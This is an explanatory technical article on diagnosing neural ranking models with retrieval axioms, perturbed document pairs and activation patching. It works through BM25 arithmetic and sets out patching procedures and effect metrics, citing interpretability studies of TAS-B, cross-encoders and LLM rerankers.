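# Activation patching and perturbation-based diagnosis of neural ranking models

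## Neural rankers and what it means to explain a score

A neural ranking model is a neural network that scores each document's relevance to a search query so that a search system can put the documents in order. Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a network produce a difference between two outputs. In ranking, a researcher runs the model on two nearly identical documents, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and measures how far the score moves. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine-learning research that studies a trained network's internal computations to try to recover the procedure it follows.

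Search engines long relied on formulas that count words, and anyone could check the arithmetic behind a result. Neural rankers order results far better, but nobody can see where the improvement comes from by looking at their weights. *Probing Ranking LLMs* (Chowdhury, Nijasure and Allan, 2025) compared the two on a standard set of test queries from 2019, using NDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the top ten results are ordered. BM25, the classic word-counting formula, scored 0.506, and a ranker built on the seven-billion-weight version of the language model Llama 2 scored 0.756.

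### Three kinds of ranker

Take the query "average snowfall nyc" and two documents of ten words each:

- Document A: "The average snowfall is 75 cm per year in NYC."
- Document B: "Heavy snowfall closed Buffalo schools, and more snowfall may follow."

A good ranker places A above B. The query and document A come from an example in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff, 2024), which brought activation patching to document retrieval.

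Large search systems usually rank documents in two stages (Xu, Mo and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval*). A fast retriever searches the whole collection, which may hold billions of documents, and returns hundreds or thousands of candidates. A slower reranker then puts the candidates in their final order.

Bi-encoders suit the retrieval stage. A bi-encoder turns the query and the document into separate vectors, typically of 768 numbers each, and scores the pair by comparing the vectors, usually with a dot product. Because a document's vector does not depend on the query, the operator can compute the vectors for the entire collection in advance. The drawback is that the model cannot directly compare "snowfall" in the query with "snowfall" in document A, because each text is reduced to a single vector before the comparison.

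A cross-encoder takes the query and document joined as one input and outputs a score. Every query word can interact with every document word inside the network, which generally gives better rankings. But the whole network has to run again for each query-document pair, so cross-encoders are practical only for reranking.

Developers can turn a large language model into a reranker by training it further on ranking data and adding a layer that outputs a score, which makes it behave much like a large cross-encoder. They can also simply prompt it. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025) distinguishes pointwise reranking, which assesses one document at a time, from pairwise reranking, which compares two documents, and listwise reranking, which orders a whole set at once. Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*,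 argued that off-the-shelf models did not fully understand pointwise and listwise prompts. Their pairwise prompts let an open model with 20 billion parameters compete with the best earlier approach, which used GPT-4. The choice of prompt also matters for explaining the result, because a pointwise prompt can produce a number for one document, such as the probability of "relevant" relative to "irrelevant" as the answer, while a listwise prompt produces a generated list with no separate score for each document to trace back.

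### From tokens to a score

Nearly all current rankers of these kinds are transformers, which all use the same few operations. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2026) describes these operations for cross-encoders built on BERT, an early transformer language model.

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A cross-encoder's input is a special [CLS] token, the query tokens, a separator, the document tokens and another separator, in that order. Each token starts as a vector from a learned table, and every layer of the network updates the vector at every position.

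A layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions. For the token at position $j$, a head compares the vector $x_j$ with the vector $x_i$ at each position $i$, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and brings back a weighted mixture:

$$\text{head}(j)=W_O\sum_i a_{ji}\,W_V x_i,\qquad a_{ji}=\operatorname{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_j)\cdot(W_K x_i)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

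The $W$ matrices are learned, $d$ is the size of the head's vectors, and softmax makes the weights positive and scales them to sum to one. The $Q$ stands for "query", but this is unrelated to the search query. For instance, a head in a cross-encoder could put most of its weight on the query's "snowfall" when it computes the update for "snowfall" in document A, and its output would then indicate a match.

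After the heads comes an MLP layer, a small feed-forward network that processes each position on its own and moves nothing between positions. The layer adds the outputs of the heads and of the MLP to the vector already there. If one leaves out a rescaling step, the final vector at a position is therefore a sum:

$$x_j^{\text{final}} = x_j^{\text{start}}+\sum_{\text{layers}}\Big(\sum_{\text{heads}}\text{head}(j)+\text{MLP}(j)\Big)$$

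Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Chen and colleagues describe it as a channel that components read from and write to, so a head in layer 1 can affect a head in layer 4 through what it adds. Researchers can therefore replace a single term of the sum and recompute everything downstream. The sum is a simplification for BERT-type models, which normalise the vector after each addition, so each term's effective size depends on the others.

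The last step turns the model's final vectors into a score. A BERT-type cross-encoder feeds the final [CLS] vector to a small output network, which produces one number, the logit. Many bi-encoders take the dot product of the two texts' final [CLS] vectors. In decoder language models such as Llama, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a reranker of that type computes its score from the last token, the only one that can attend to the entire input.

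Even a small ranker has many parts to examine. TAS-B, the bi-encoder that Chen and colleagues studied, has 6 layers with 12 attention heads each, and each of the 72 heads produces an output vector, called an activation, at every token position.

### BM25 by hand

BM25 is the usual point of comparison for what a neural ranker might be computing. In the form that Xu and colleagues give, the score of document $D$ for query $Q$ is

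$$\text{BM25}(Q,D)=\sum_{t\in Q\cap D}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f_t\,(k_1+1)}{f_t+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)},\qquad \text{IDF}(t)=\log\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}$$

The sum runs over the query words that occur in the document. Four ingredients go into it:

- Term frequency, $f_t$, is the number of times the word occurs in the document.
- Saturation comes from having $f_t$ both above and below the fraction line, so that each repetition adds less than the one before. The constant $k_1$ sets how fast the gain levels off.
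- IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives more weight to rare words. $N$ is the number of documents in the collection and $n_t$ the number that contain the word.
- Length normalisation compares the document's length $|D|$ with the average, avgdl, and discounts matches in long documents. The constant $b$ sets how strongly.

Suppose the collection has 1,000 documents averaging ten words each, and set $k_1=1.2$ and $b=0.75$, both within the usual ranges. The scores below for the two snowfall documents use natural logarithms and invented document counts.

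| Query word | Documents containing it | IDF | Contribution in A | Contribution in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| average | 100 | 2.19 | 2.19 | 0 |
| snowfall | 10 | 4.55 | 4.55 | 6.25 |
| nyc | 20 | 3.87 | 3.87 | 0 |
| Total | | | 10.61 | 6.25 |

Document B has "snowfall" twice, but the second occurrence adds only 1.71 to the 4.55 from the first. A third, at the same document length, would add 0.89. The contribution of "snowfall" can never exceed 10.00 here, so repeating it more often would not rank B above A. If B were twenty words long with the same two occurrences, its score would fall to 4.88.

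### Response, content and use

The table is enough to explain why A scored higher under BM25, but for a neural ranker that question splits into separate questions that need different evidence.

A researcher can test how a ranker's score responds to a changed input by adding "snowfall" to the end of one copy of document A and a neutral word such as "a" to another, so that the lengths match. BM25 scores the two copies 11.90 and 10.19. A neural ranker will also produce a gap, which the researcher can measure without examining the model's internals. Retrieval axioms, which are formal rules for how a good ranker's score should respond to such changes, specify which copy should score higher. The researcher cannot tell from the gap which layers or heads produced it.

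One can also ask what information an activation contains, and whether the model uses it. The vector at the added "snowfall" might, for example, encode that the word has occurred before, but this information may have no effect on the score. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes a field divided in this way, with behavioural studies that tested predictions but ignored the model's internals, and structural studies that examined the internals without connecting them to the predictions.

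The standard tool for studying what a model's internal representations contain is probing. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines this as training a classifier to predict some property from those representations. If the classifier succeeds, the representations contain enough information to recover the property.

Chowdhury and colleagues applied the idea to four language models that they or others had fine-tuned for ranking. They took 500 queries with 100 candidate documents each, recorded the activations after the MLP in every layer, and averaged them over the tokens. They then fitted sparse linear regressions to predict each of 19 traditional ranking features from those averages. In all four models, the regressions explained between 95% and 98% of the variation in the number of query words that a document covers, which is three for document A and one for B. They found no discernible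 representation of the BM25 score itself.

We cannot conclude from this that these models rank by coverage or that they ignore BM25. Coverage correlates with many other properties of a document, and Chowdhury and colleagues did not analyse the correlations among their features. A probe can also succeed because the information is there by coincidence or, as Vig and colleagues point out, because the probe has learned something the model never did. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models trained on tasks that required a linguistic property, such as the tense of a sentence, with models trained on tasks that did not. When the researchers also trained the word embeddings from scratch, to isolate the effect of the task, probes recovered the property about equally well from both.

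The negative result on BM25 is even weaker, because the probe tests only for what a linear formula can extract from activations averaged over the whole input. A ranker could store the components of BM25 at separate positions, or combine them non-linearly, and the probe would miss it.

Chowdhury and colleagues list as a limitation that probing is correlational, and they added a partial check. They used a gradient-based approximation to estimate how much individual neurons contributed to ranking quality. The neuron groups their probes picked out fell within the 95th percentile of contribution in 79 of 100 cases for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 ranker and in 84 of 100 for the 13-billion-parameter one. This is decent evidence that the neurons matter, but the ranking might still depend on something other than the probed features that the same neurons encode.

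### The origin of activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a ranker uses information in its activations by intervening on them. A researcher runs the ranker on document A with the extra "snowfall" and stores the activations. They then run it on the copy with the neutral word, but replace one activation, such as the output of a single head, with the stored one. If the score rises towards that of the "snowfall" version, the head's output carries part of the difference and the rest of the network acts on it. If the score doesn't change, this replacement alone was not enough to pass the difference on.

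The logic comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method. Vig and colleagues explain it with the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects their health, so the drug affects their health both directly and through the aspirin, which is the mediator. In their study of gender bias in language models, the mediator is a neuron or an attention head.

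In one of their examples, the model continued "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. To measure how much of the change runs through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the sentence and set that neuron to the value it takes for "man", which is already a patch. They could run the network on the same sentence with and without this change, whereas nobody in a medical trial can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

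Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a variant of activation patching called causal tracing to find where a language model stores facts. They added random noise to the vectors of a sentence's subject, which made the model less likely to produce the correct word, and then restored internal vectors from the run without noise. Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, it gave the correct word an average probability of 27.0% without noise. With the noise added, restoring the single most effective vector at the subject's last token brought the average back to 19.5%.

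Other patching experiments replace the noise with a second meaningful prompt. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple example in which a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and the researcher inserts an activation from the model's run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" to see whether the answer shifts towards "Paris".

A ranker outputs a score with no correct value, rather than a word such as "Rome" or "Paris". When Chen and colleagues adapted patching to retrieval in 2024, they therefore compared two versions of a document for the same query and measured the share of the score gap that a patch restores. In TAS-B, they traced the effect of repeated query words to a group of attention heads. *MechIR* (Parry, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a software package that runs such experiments on both bi-encoders and cross-encoders. The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation,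 since every patch requires another run of the model. Vast and colleagues wanted to compare three cross-encoders across many datasets, so they left patching out and used methods that require less computation.

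## Building pairs of documents that differ in one property

Activation patching can locate only what differs between the two documents. If one copy of document A has an extra "snowfall" and is also a word longer, a patch that raises the score may carry information about either difference. Researchers therefore try to change one property at a time, and they use retrieval axioms to choose changes for which they know in advance which document should score higher.

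### Five axioms as recipes

*A Formal Study of Information Retrieval Heuristics* (Fang, Tao and Zhai, 2004) sets out six constraints that any reasonable scoring formula should satisfy. Four of them recur in work on neural rankers. Here, $c(w,d)$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in document $d$, $|d|$ is the document's length, and $f(d,q)$ is its score on query $q$.

- TFC1: for a one-word query $w$ and $|d_1|=|d_2|$, if $c(w,d_1)>c(w,d_2)$, then $f(d_1,q)>f(d_2,q)$.
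- TFC2: for three documents of equal length, where $d_1$ contains $w$ at least once, $d_2$ contains it once more than $d_1$, and $d_3$ once more than $d_2$, $f(d_2,q)-f(d_1,q)>f(d_3,q)-f(d_2,q)$.
- TDC: if two documents have equal length and the same total count of the query words $w_1$ and $w_2$, and $w_1$ has the higher IDF, then the document with more occurrences of $w_1$ should score at least as high.
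- LNC1: if $d_2$ has one more occurrence of some non-query word than $d_1$ and the same query-word counts, then $f(d_1,q)\ge f(d_2,q)$.

STMC1, which came later, covers words of similar meaning. *Diagnosing BERT with Retrieval Heuristics* (Câmara and Hauff, 2020) restates its original form, in which the query and the two documents are each a single word, and all three words are different. The document whose word is closer in meaning to the query word should score higher.

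Each axiom gives a way to edit document A, "The average snowfall is 75 cm per year in NYC." In the table, "A + a" means document A with the word "a" added at the end. The numbers are BM25 scores for the query "average snowfall nyc", calculated with the same constants and invented document counts as before.

| Axiom | Should be higher | Should be lower |
|---|---|---|
| TFC1, more occurrences | A + snowfall: 11.90 | A + a: 10.19 |
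| TFC2, diminishing returns | Gain from a second "snowfall": 1.72 | Gain from a third: 0.93 |
| TDC, more discriminative words | A + snowfall: 11.90 | A + average: 11.02 |
| LNC1, irrelevant length | A: 10.61 | A + guantanamo: 10.19 |
| STMC1, similar words | A + blizzard: 10.19 | A + a: 10.19 |

BM25 scores the two STMC1 copies equally because "blizzard" is not in the query. A neural ranker that scores them differently is therefore using information that BM25 cannot capture.

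Fang and colleagues described their constraints as necessary but not sufficient for good ranking, and none of the three classic formulas they examined met all six unconditionally. BM25 breaks TFC1 when a query word occurs in more than half of the collection, because the word's IDF is then negative. If "the" occurred in 900 of the 1,000 documents, each additional "the" would lower the score. So it is better to treat an axiom as a hypothesis about a neural ranker than as a rule it must follow.

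Different teams have turned the same axioms into different edits. Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, illustrate theirs with the document "Quebec is a small city in Canada." They append "Quebec" for TFC1 and "Toronto" for STMC1. To find the similar word, they had GPT-4o propose 20 candidates and chose the one whose embedding in the cross-encoder was most similar. A higher score after this edit shows that the model is sensitive to related words, but not necessarily that it ranks well, since someone searching for Quebec may have no use for Toronto. Lu and colleagues built no pairs for TDC. They used other methods to isolate IDF because it is a separate factor in BM25, whereas saturation and length act through term frequency.

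### Adding and removing "snowfall"

Chen and colleagues tested TFC1 in two ways. For injection, they drew a word at random from the query and appended it to the document. With "snowfall" as the word, the pair is:

- Baseline document: "The average snowfall is 75 cm per year in NYC. a"
- Perturbed document: "The average snowfall is 75 cm per year in NYC. snowfall"

For replacement, they left the baseline document as it was and swapped every occurrence of the chosen word for a filler token:

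- Baseline document: "The average snowfall is 75 cm per year in NYC."
- Perturbed document: "The average a is 75 cm per year in NYC."

Injection should raise the score and replacement should lower it. Under BM25, replacement lowers it from 10.61 to 6.06. Replacement removes the only "snowfall" from Document A, so it shows the effect of the word's presence, while injection shows the effect of repeating it.

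The filler in the injected pair's baseline makes the two documents the same length. Without it, the comparison would be between A at 10.61 and A + snowfall at 11.90, and the gap of 1.30 would combine a gain of 1.71 from the extra match with a loss of 0.42 from the extra length. The filler removes that loss from the comparison. It also gives both inputs the same number of token positions, so a researcher can copy the activation at one position to the same position in the other run. If the tokenizer splits a query word into three pieces, the baseline needs three filler tokens.

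The position of the added word also affects the score. When Chen and colleagues moved an injected word through the documents of five queries, the average score fell as the word moved towards the end. They suggest that TAS-B learned this from its training data, MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and web passages in which document titles come at the start of the text. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in every bi-encoder they tested. When they moved the one sentence that answers the query from the start of a document to later positions, the scores consistently fell.

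For the same reason, the filler has to be in the same position as the injected word. Chen and colleagues' 2024 paper describes the baseline correctly, but their released code put the filler in a different position, as van Marken and Petcu (2025) report in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*. Correcting this changed which tokens appeared to matter most and reduced the number of important attention heads from four to three.

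The random choice of word causes another problem. Chen and colleagues give the example query "What is the acceptance rate at Wellesley?", where a random draw is as likely to pick "the" as "Wellesley". An extra "Wellesley" should clearly raise the document's score, but an extra "the" will probably change it little and may even lower it under BM25. A pair with almost no score gap is useless for patching, because there is hardly any difference to trace. They mention drawing only nouns as one remedy, but instead filtered the queries afterwards.

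### Keeping the 100 most responsive queries

Chen and colleagues retrieved the top 100 documents for each of the roughly 6,800 queries in MS MARCO's development set, perturbed every document and scored it again. They then kept the 100 queries with the largest average change in score per document. They did this separately for injection and replacement, which left about 10,000 pairs of each kind.

Filtering by score change makes the patching results much easier to read. Researchers report a patch's effect as a share of the score gap, so when the gap is close to zero, a tiny fluctuation can look like an enormous effect. The filter also removes most of the queries for which a word like "the" was drawn.

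The retained queries make up about 1.5% of the original set and are the ones on which the ranker responds most strongly to the edit, so the results describe how TAS-B handles an extra query word when that word strongly affects the score. The response was weaker on the other queries, and the ranker might produce it through a different mechanism. The averaging also hides variation within a query. All 100 documents for a query get the same extra word, regardless of what they already contain, and van Marken and Petcu suggest choosing the word separately for each document. Even after the filter, the edit lowered the score in about 8% of the injected pairs.

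Descriptions of how the words were chosen also differ. Chen and colleagues describe a random draw, whereas van Marken and Petcu say the chosen word is the one in the query that changes the average score most. If the second description is right, the selection favours strong responses twice over. *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models* (Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu, 2025) used the finished dataset because the 2024 paper lacked the details needed to rebuild it.

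Lu and colleagues later built all their datasets from the 2024 pairs, and van Marken and Petcu reused the same queries and words to study TFC2. These studies therefore examined saturation, similar words, document length and a different type of ranker using queries that Chen and colleagues had picked for their response to one added word.

### What changed inputs show on their own

Researchers compared rankers' scores on pairs of documents before anyone patched a ranker. A patching study needs this comparison first, to establish whether the difference between the documents changes the ranker's score.

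Câmara and Hauff looked for existing pairs. They trained a cross-encoder based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on a collection of 3.2 million web documents. For each test query, they searched the top 100 documents for pairs that fitted one of nine axioms, with some of the conditions relaxed. For example, TFC1 required one document to contain each query word at least as often as the other did and more query words in total, with a length difference of at most ten. They found 119,690 pairs for TFC1. They compared DistilBERT with query likelihood, a word-counting formula.

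DistilBERT ranked far better than query likelihood, with an NDCG of 0.36 against 0.26. Yet it ordered only 61% of the TFC1 pairs as the axiom requires, against 99% for query likelihood. On the pairs for LNC1, STMC1 and the paper's version of TDC, it scored 50% or 51%, about what chance would give. The paper's conclusion was that the existing axioms were not suitable for analysing BERT.

Fang and colleagues showed that query likelihood, in the version used here, satisfies LNC1 and TFC2 unconditionally. It still got only 50% of the LNC1 pairs and 70% of the TFC2 cases right, so the pairs must explain at least part of the failure. Two web documents that match on query-word counts still differ in topic, wording and quality, and a good ranker also responds to those differences.

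MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues (2020) used both natural and edited pairs in *ABNIRML*. A pair counts as +1 if the first document outscores the second by more than a threshold $\delta$, as −1 if the second outscores the first by more than $\delta$, and as 0 otherwise. The result of a test is the average over all pairs. They set $\delta$ for each ranker to the median score gap between neighbouring documents in its top ten, so that a difference counts only if it could plausibly change the order. The table gives some results for BM25 and two cross-encoders, one built on BERT and one on T5. A positive number means that the document with the property in the left column tends to score higher.

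| Property | BM25 | BERT | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More query-word occurrences, equal length | +1.00 | +0.54 | +0.52 |
| Higher human relevance grade, equal query-word counts | −0.03 | +0.34 | +0.41 |
| Words in random order | 0.00 | −0.38 | −0.72 |
| Stop words and punctuation removed | 0.00 | +0.18 | −0.83 |
| Non-relevant sentence added to a relevant document | −0.18 | +0.13 | +0.27 |

The top row shows that both neural rankers respond clearly to term frequency, which makes TFC1 a sensible starting point for patching. The next two rows show that word counts leave much of the rankers' behaviour unexplained. Both rankers score more relevant documents above less relevant ones when the counts are equal, and both give lower scores to shuffled text, even though shuffling doesn't change the counts.

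The last two rows show problems that can arise when building pairs. Removing stop words and punctuation strongly affects T5's scores, so a filler such as "a" may not be neutral for every ranker. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the end of a relevant document tends to raise the neural scores, contrary to LNC1. MacAvaney and colleagues doubt that length alone explains this, since length had little effect in their other tests.

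More recently, Fayyaz and colleagues tested other edits on newer models, using 250 pairs for each of several properties. They found that bi-encoders gave higher scores to shorter documents, to repeated names and to exact spellings, such as "Seyhun" rather than "Seyhoun". They then built pairs that combined these properties. In one pair, the first document repeated the name of a video game three times without naming its publisher, while the second named the publisher in the middle of unrelated text about a Nigerian town. The retrievers chose the document with the answer in less than 10% of these pairs. This is a serious weakness, but because several properties change together, the test does not show how much each contributes.

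Even capitalization can affect a model's rankings. *When Claims Evolve* (2025), which used factual claims as queries, found that putting them in upper case lowered the score of one embedding model, all-distilroberta-v1, by 23.7 points on a measure of ranking quality but did not affect BM25. A researcher who appends "nyc" to a document that contains "NYC" may therefore be adding a different token for some models.

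Large language models do not always respond to extra query words. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) inserted query words into passages of random words, and GPT-4 labelled some of them relevant. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) repeated the idea with two language models as judges but found a low or negligible effect, although inserting whole sentences had a large one. For models like these, a TFC1 pair may produce too small a score difference for patching. Negation tests something different, because a small edit reverses the meaning while leaving most of the words unchanged. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof et al., 2025) tested rankers on a negation benchmark and found that listwise language-model rerankers did best, though still worse than people.

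Where a listwise reranker places a document can also depend on the other candidates and their order. *ResRank* (2026) reports that reversing the input order of the candidates lowered its reranker's average score on BEIR, a standard set of retrieval benchmarks, by more than 6 points. For such a model, both documents in a pair must therefore appear at the same position in the list, with the same neighbours.

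*Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (Arat and Sefer, 2026) compared three language models' rankings of news articles with BM25's. For each of 345 topics, the models received the same eight articles in the same shuffled order. The rank correlation with BM25, where 1 means identical order and 0 no relation, was 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.41 for GPT-5-mini, so these models do not simply reproduce BM25's ranking. But Arat and Sefer did not edit the articles, and their comparison cannot show which property of an article moved it up or down.

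### When the pair is faulty

Most pairs in the 2024 replacement dataset consisted of two identical texts. Van Marken and Petcu counted 1,837 replacements, which changed only 1,029 documents, about 10% of the total. This is surprising, because documents that rank highly for a query usually contain its main word. Identical texts have identical activations and scores, so patching changes nothing and the score gap used as the divisor is zero. Van Marken and Petcu judged the results unreliable and left replacement out of their study. The identical pairs may explain why Chen and colleagues found no important heads with this dataset.

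Document length is difficult to isolate for another reason. Savolainen and colleagues first built their LNC1 pairs by adding one filler token, but TAS-B's scores did not fall consistently. Adding a single "guantanamo", a word found in none of their queries or documents, did not work reliably either. Scores fell reliably only when they doubled the length of each document with repetitions of "guantanamo" and gave the baseline document the same number of padding tokens, the blanks that models use to bring texts to equal length. But a passage followed by dozens of copies of one place name is unlike anything in the training data, so the repetition or the new topic could have caused the drop as much as the length did.

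Câmara and Hauff appended documents to themselves to test LNC2, which holds that duplicating a document's text should not lower its score. DistilBERT scored the duplicated version lower almost every time. They point out that the model had seen no such texts in training, and that one can reasonably argue that a duplicate adds nothing new.

Lu and colleagues lengthened their documents with ordinary sentences from other queries' documents, such as one about papaya ice cream. This text is more natural, but adding it is also the edit that raised scores in MacAvaney and colleagues' tests, so a researcher has to check whether each edit raised or lowered the score before patching. Savolainen and colleagues found that when some pairs follow the axiom and others break it, patching produces a mixture of positive and negative values that is hard to interpret.

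For TFC2, van Marken and Petcu appended $K$ copies of the query word and a filler to the baseline document, and $K+1$ copies of the query word to the perturbed one, with $K$ from 1 to 10. At $K=10$, the perturbed version of document A would end in eleven copies of "snowfall". They acknowledge that such text is probably unlike what the model saw in training. The score gap also shrinks as $K$ grows, which makes the measured effects unstable, and at $K=10$ the extra word lowered the score in 39% of pairs.

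Lu and colleagues avoided the pile-up by having GPT-4o write five sentences about the query word, each beginning with a pronoun, and then replacing the pronouns with the word one sentence at a time. "It is in Canada. It is a fun city." becomes "Quebec is in Canada. It is a fun city." and then "Quebec is in Canada. Quebec is a fun city." The text stays readable and its length hardly changes. However, the first replacement also makes clear what "it" refers to, and it raises the count from zero to one, while TFC2 applies only to documents that already contain the word.

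### Small edits or a different document

All these edits leave most of the document unchanged. Liu, Mao and Wen (2025) argued in *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?* that such small edits are not enough when a language model judges relevance by answering "yes" or "no". Document A answers the query about New York's snowfall with or without an extra "snowfall" at the end, so the right answer is "yes" for both versions.

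They therefore replaced the whole document. For each of 100 queries from MS MARCO, they paired a passage people had marked as relevant with a non-relevant one from BM25's top 100, and cut the longer passage to the length of the shorter. The expected answer changes from "yes" to "no", which gives a large difference to trace. Because the non-relevant passage comes from BM25's results, it usually shares words with the query, so word overlap alone is less likely to separate the two.

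The drawback is that the passages can differ in almost everything, including subject, style and sentence structure, and not only in whether they answer the query. Shortening a passage may also remove the answer. If copying an activation restores the "yes", that activation carries something that distinguishes the relevant passage from the other one, but the pair cannot show which property that is. With an injected "snowfall", the property is known, but the edit may have little to do with how the model normally judges relevance.

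An edit of one sentence lies between these extremes. For the query "What is the sister city of Leonessa?", Fayyaz and colleagues began one document with a sentence naming Leonessa's sister city, the French town of Gonesse, and the other with a sentence that mentions Leonessa but not Gonesse. The remaining sentences were identical, so the pair tests the effect of including the answer while the subject stays the same, although the opening sentences also differ in wording and length. Most of the bi-encoders they tested were trained on human relevance labels. The basic version of Contriever was not, and it tended to give the higher score to the document without the answer.

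## Copying activations between runs and measuring the effect

Once a pair of documents produces a clear difference in score, a researcher can start patching. Chen and colleagues set out the procedure for retrieval as three runs of the ranker, the last of which is repeated many times:

1. Source run: run the ranker on the query and the document that should score higher. Store the activations and record the score.
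2. Receiving run: run it on the query and the other document, and record the score.
3. Patched run: run it on the receiving document again, but replace one activation with the stored one from the source run. Everything before the patch stays as it was in the receiving run, and the later layers compute with the new value. Record the score.
4. Repeat step 3 for every activation of interest, then repeat the whole procedure for the other pairs and average the results.

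For injection, the source is the copy of document A with the added "snowfall", and the copy with the filler receives the activation. Replacement reverses the roles of the baseline and perturbed documents, so the unedited document A is the source and the copy without "snowfall" receives the activation. Either way, the activation comes from the document with more occurrences of the word, so an effective patch raises the score.

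This convention depends on a prediction about which document will score higher, and not every study follows it. Savolainen and colleagues tested document length by copying activations from the document padded out with "guantanamo", which they expected to score lower, so a patch that carries length information lowers the score. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, compared documents that were identical except for male, female or neutral wording. They scored both versions first and always copied from the higher-scoring one. This guarantees a positive gap, but it pools pairs in which the male version scored higher with pairs in which the female version did. The average effect therefore shows how sensitive a component is to gender, but not which gender it favours.

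Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that copying in one direction tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying in the other tests whether it is necessary, and that the two tests can give different results.

The measured effect also depends on how the receiving input is made. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL with random noise and with swapped words, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". The peak effect was two to five times as high with noise. They suspect that noise partly disrupts the model's normal processing by giving it inputs unlike its training data. Effect sizes are therefore hard to compare between studies that built their input pairs differently.

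### Where to patch

A researcher can replace activations at several sites, from the full residual stream at a token position down to the output of a single attention head.

| Site | What the patch replaces | What an effect can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one position | Everything accumulated at that token so far | Where the information is at that depth |
| Attention output, one position | The combined output of a layer's heads at that token | Whether that layer moved the information there |
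| MLP output, one position | What the MLP added at that token | Whether the MLP computed something relevant there |
| One head, all positions | The head's output throughout the document | Which head carries the difference |
| One head, one position | The head's output at a single token | Where that head's output matters |

Some patching results are guaranteed by the setup. If two documents differ in a single token, patching the residual stream at that token before the first layer is the same as changing the word, so it must restore the whole gap. Patching the residual stream at every position at once must also restore it, because all later computation then matches the source run. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff found an effect at the gendered words before the first layer and concluded that the signal is already in the input embeddings, but with pairs that differ in one token, the signal cannot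 start anywhere else.

In the later layers of a bi-encoder that takes its document vector from [CLS], Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff saw the effect decline at the gendered words and grow at [CLS]. In a bi-encoder that averages the final vectors of all tokens, the effect stayed at the gendered words, since these contribute to the average directly and the information does not have to move elsewhere.

Documents differ in length and wording, so averaging the results for, say, position 12 over many documents would be meaningless. Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore sorted positions into six classes: [CLS], the injected word, earlier occurrences of the same word, other query words, all remaining words, and the final separator. For prompted language models, Liu and colleagues used four classes: the document, the query, the instruction, and the last token.

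The two documents must also line up token by token. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for patching models that score a language model's answers, cuts the source activations to the length of the receiving input and copies them position by position. This makes the code run, but if one text has an extra word in the middle, every later activation is copied to the wrong word.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large sites such as the residual stream, then moving to smaller ones, and finally using path patching, which restricts a patch to the route between two components. But a weak result at a large site does not rule out a strong one at a smaller site. Chen and colleagues saw no substantial effect in TAS-B when they patched attention outputs or MLP outputs, but did find one when they patched individual heads.

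### The share of the gap that a patch restores

The raw change in score is hard to compare between pairs, because an extra "snowfall" may add four points to one document and one point to another. Researchers therefore divide it by the gap between the source and receiving runs:

$$\text{patching effect}=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{receiving}}}{s_{\text{source}}-s_{\text{receiving}}}$$

A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it restored the whole gap. The formula does not confine the result to this range, as these invented scores show:

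| Case | Receiving | Source | Patched | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial restoration | 80 | 84 | 83 | 0.75 |
| Overshoot | 80 | 84 | 85 | 1.25 |
| Patch lowers the score | 80 | 84 | 79 | −0.25 |
| Very small gap | 80 | 80.2 | 83 | 15 |
| Source scores lower than expected | 80 | 79 | 79.25 | 0.75 |

In the fourth case the patch adds the same three points as in the first, but the effect is twenty times as large because the gap is only 0.2. One pair with such a small gap can dominate an average. If nine pairs have an effect of 0.75 and one has an effect of 15, the average is 2.18, and a typical patch would appear to restore more than twice the gap. Dividing the total change by the total gap gives 0.83 for the same ten pairs.

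The last case is harder to notice. The extra word was expected to raise the score but lowered it by one point, and the patch lowered it by 0.75. Both changes are negative, so their ratio, the effect, is 0.75, the same as in the first case, where the patch raised the score. A patch that raised this document's score to 83 would have an effect of −3. Some pairs in the injection dataset have this reversed gap, so a researcher should report the raw score changes alongside the ratio.

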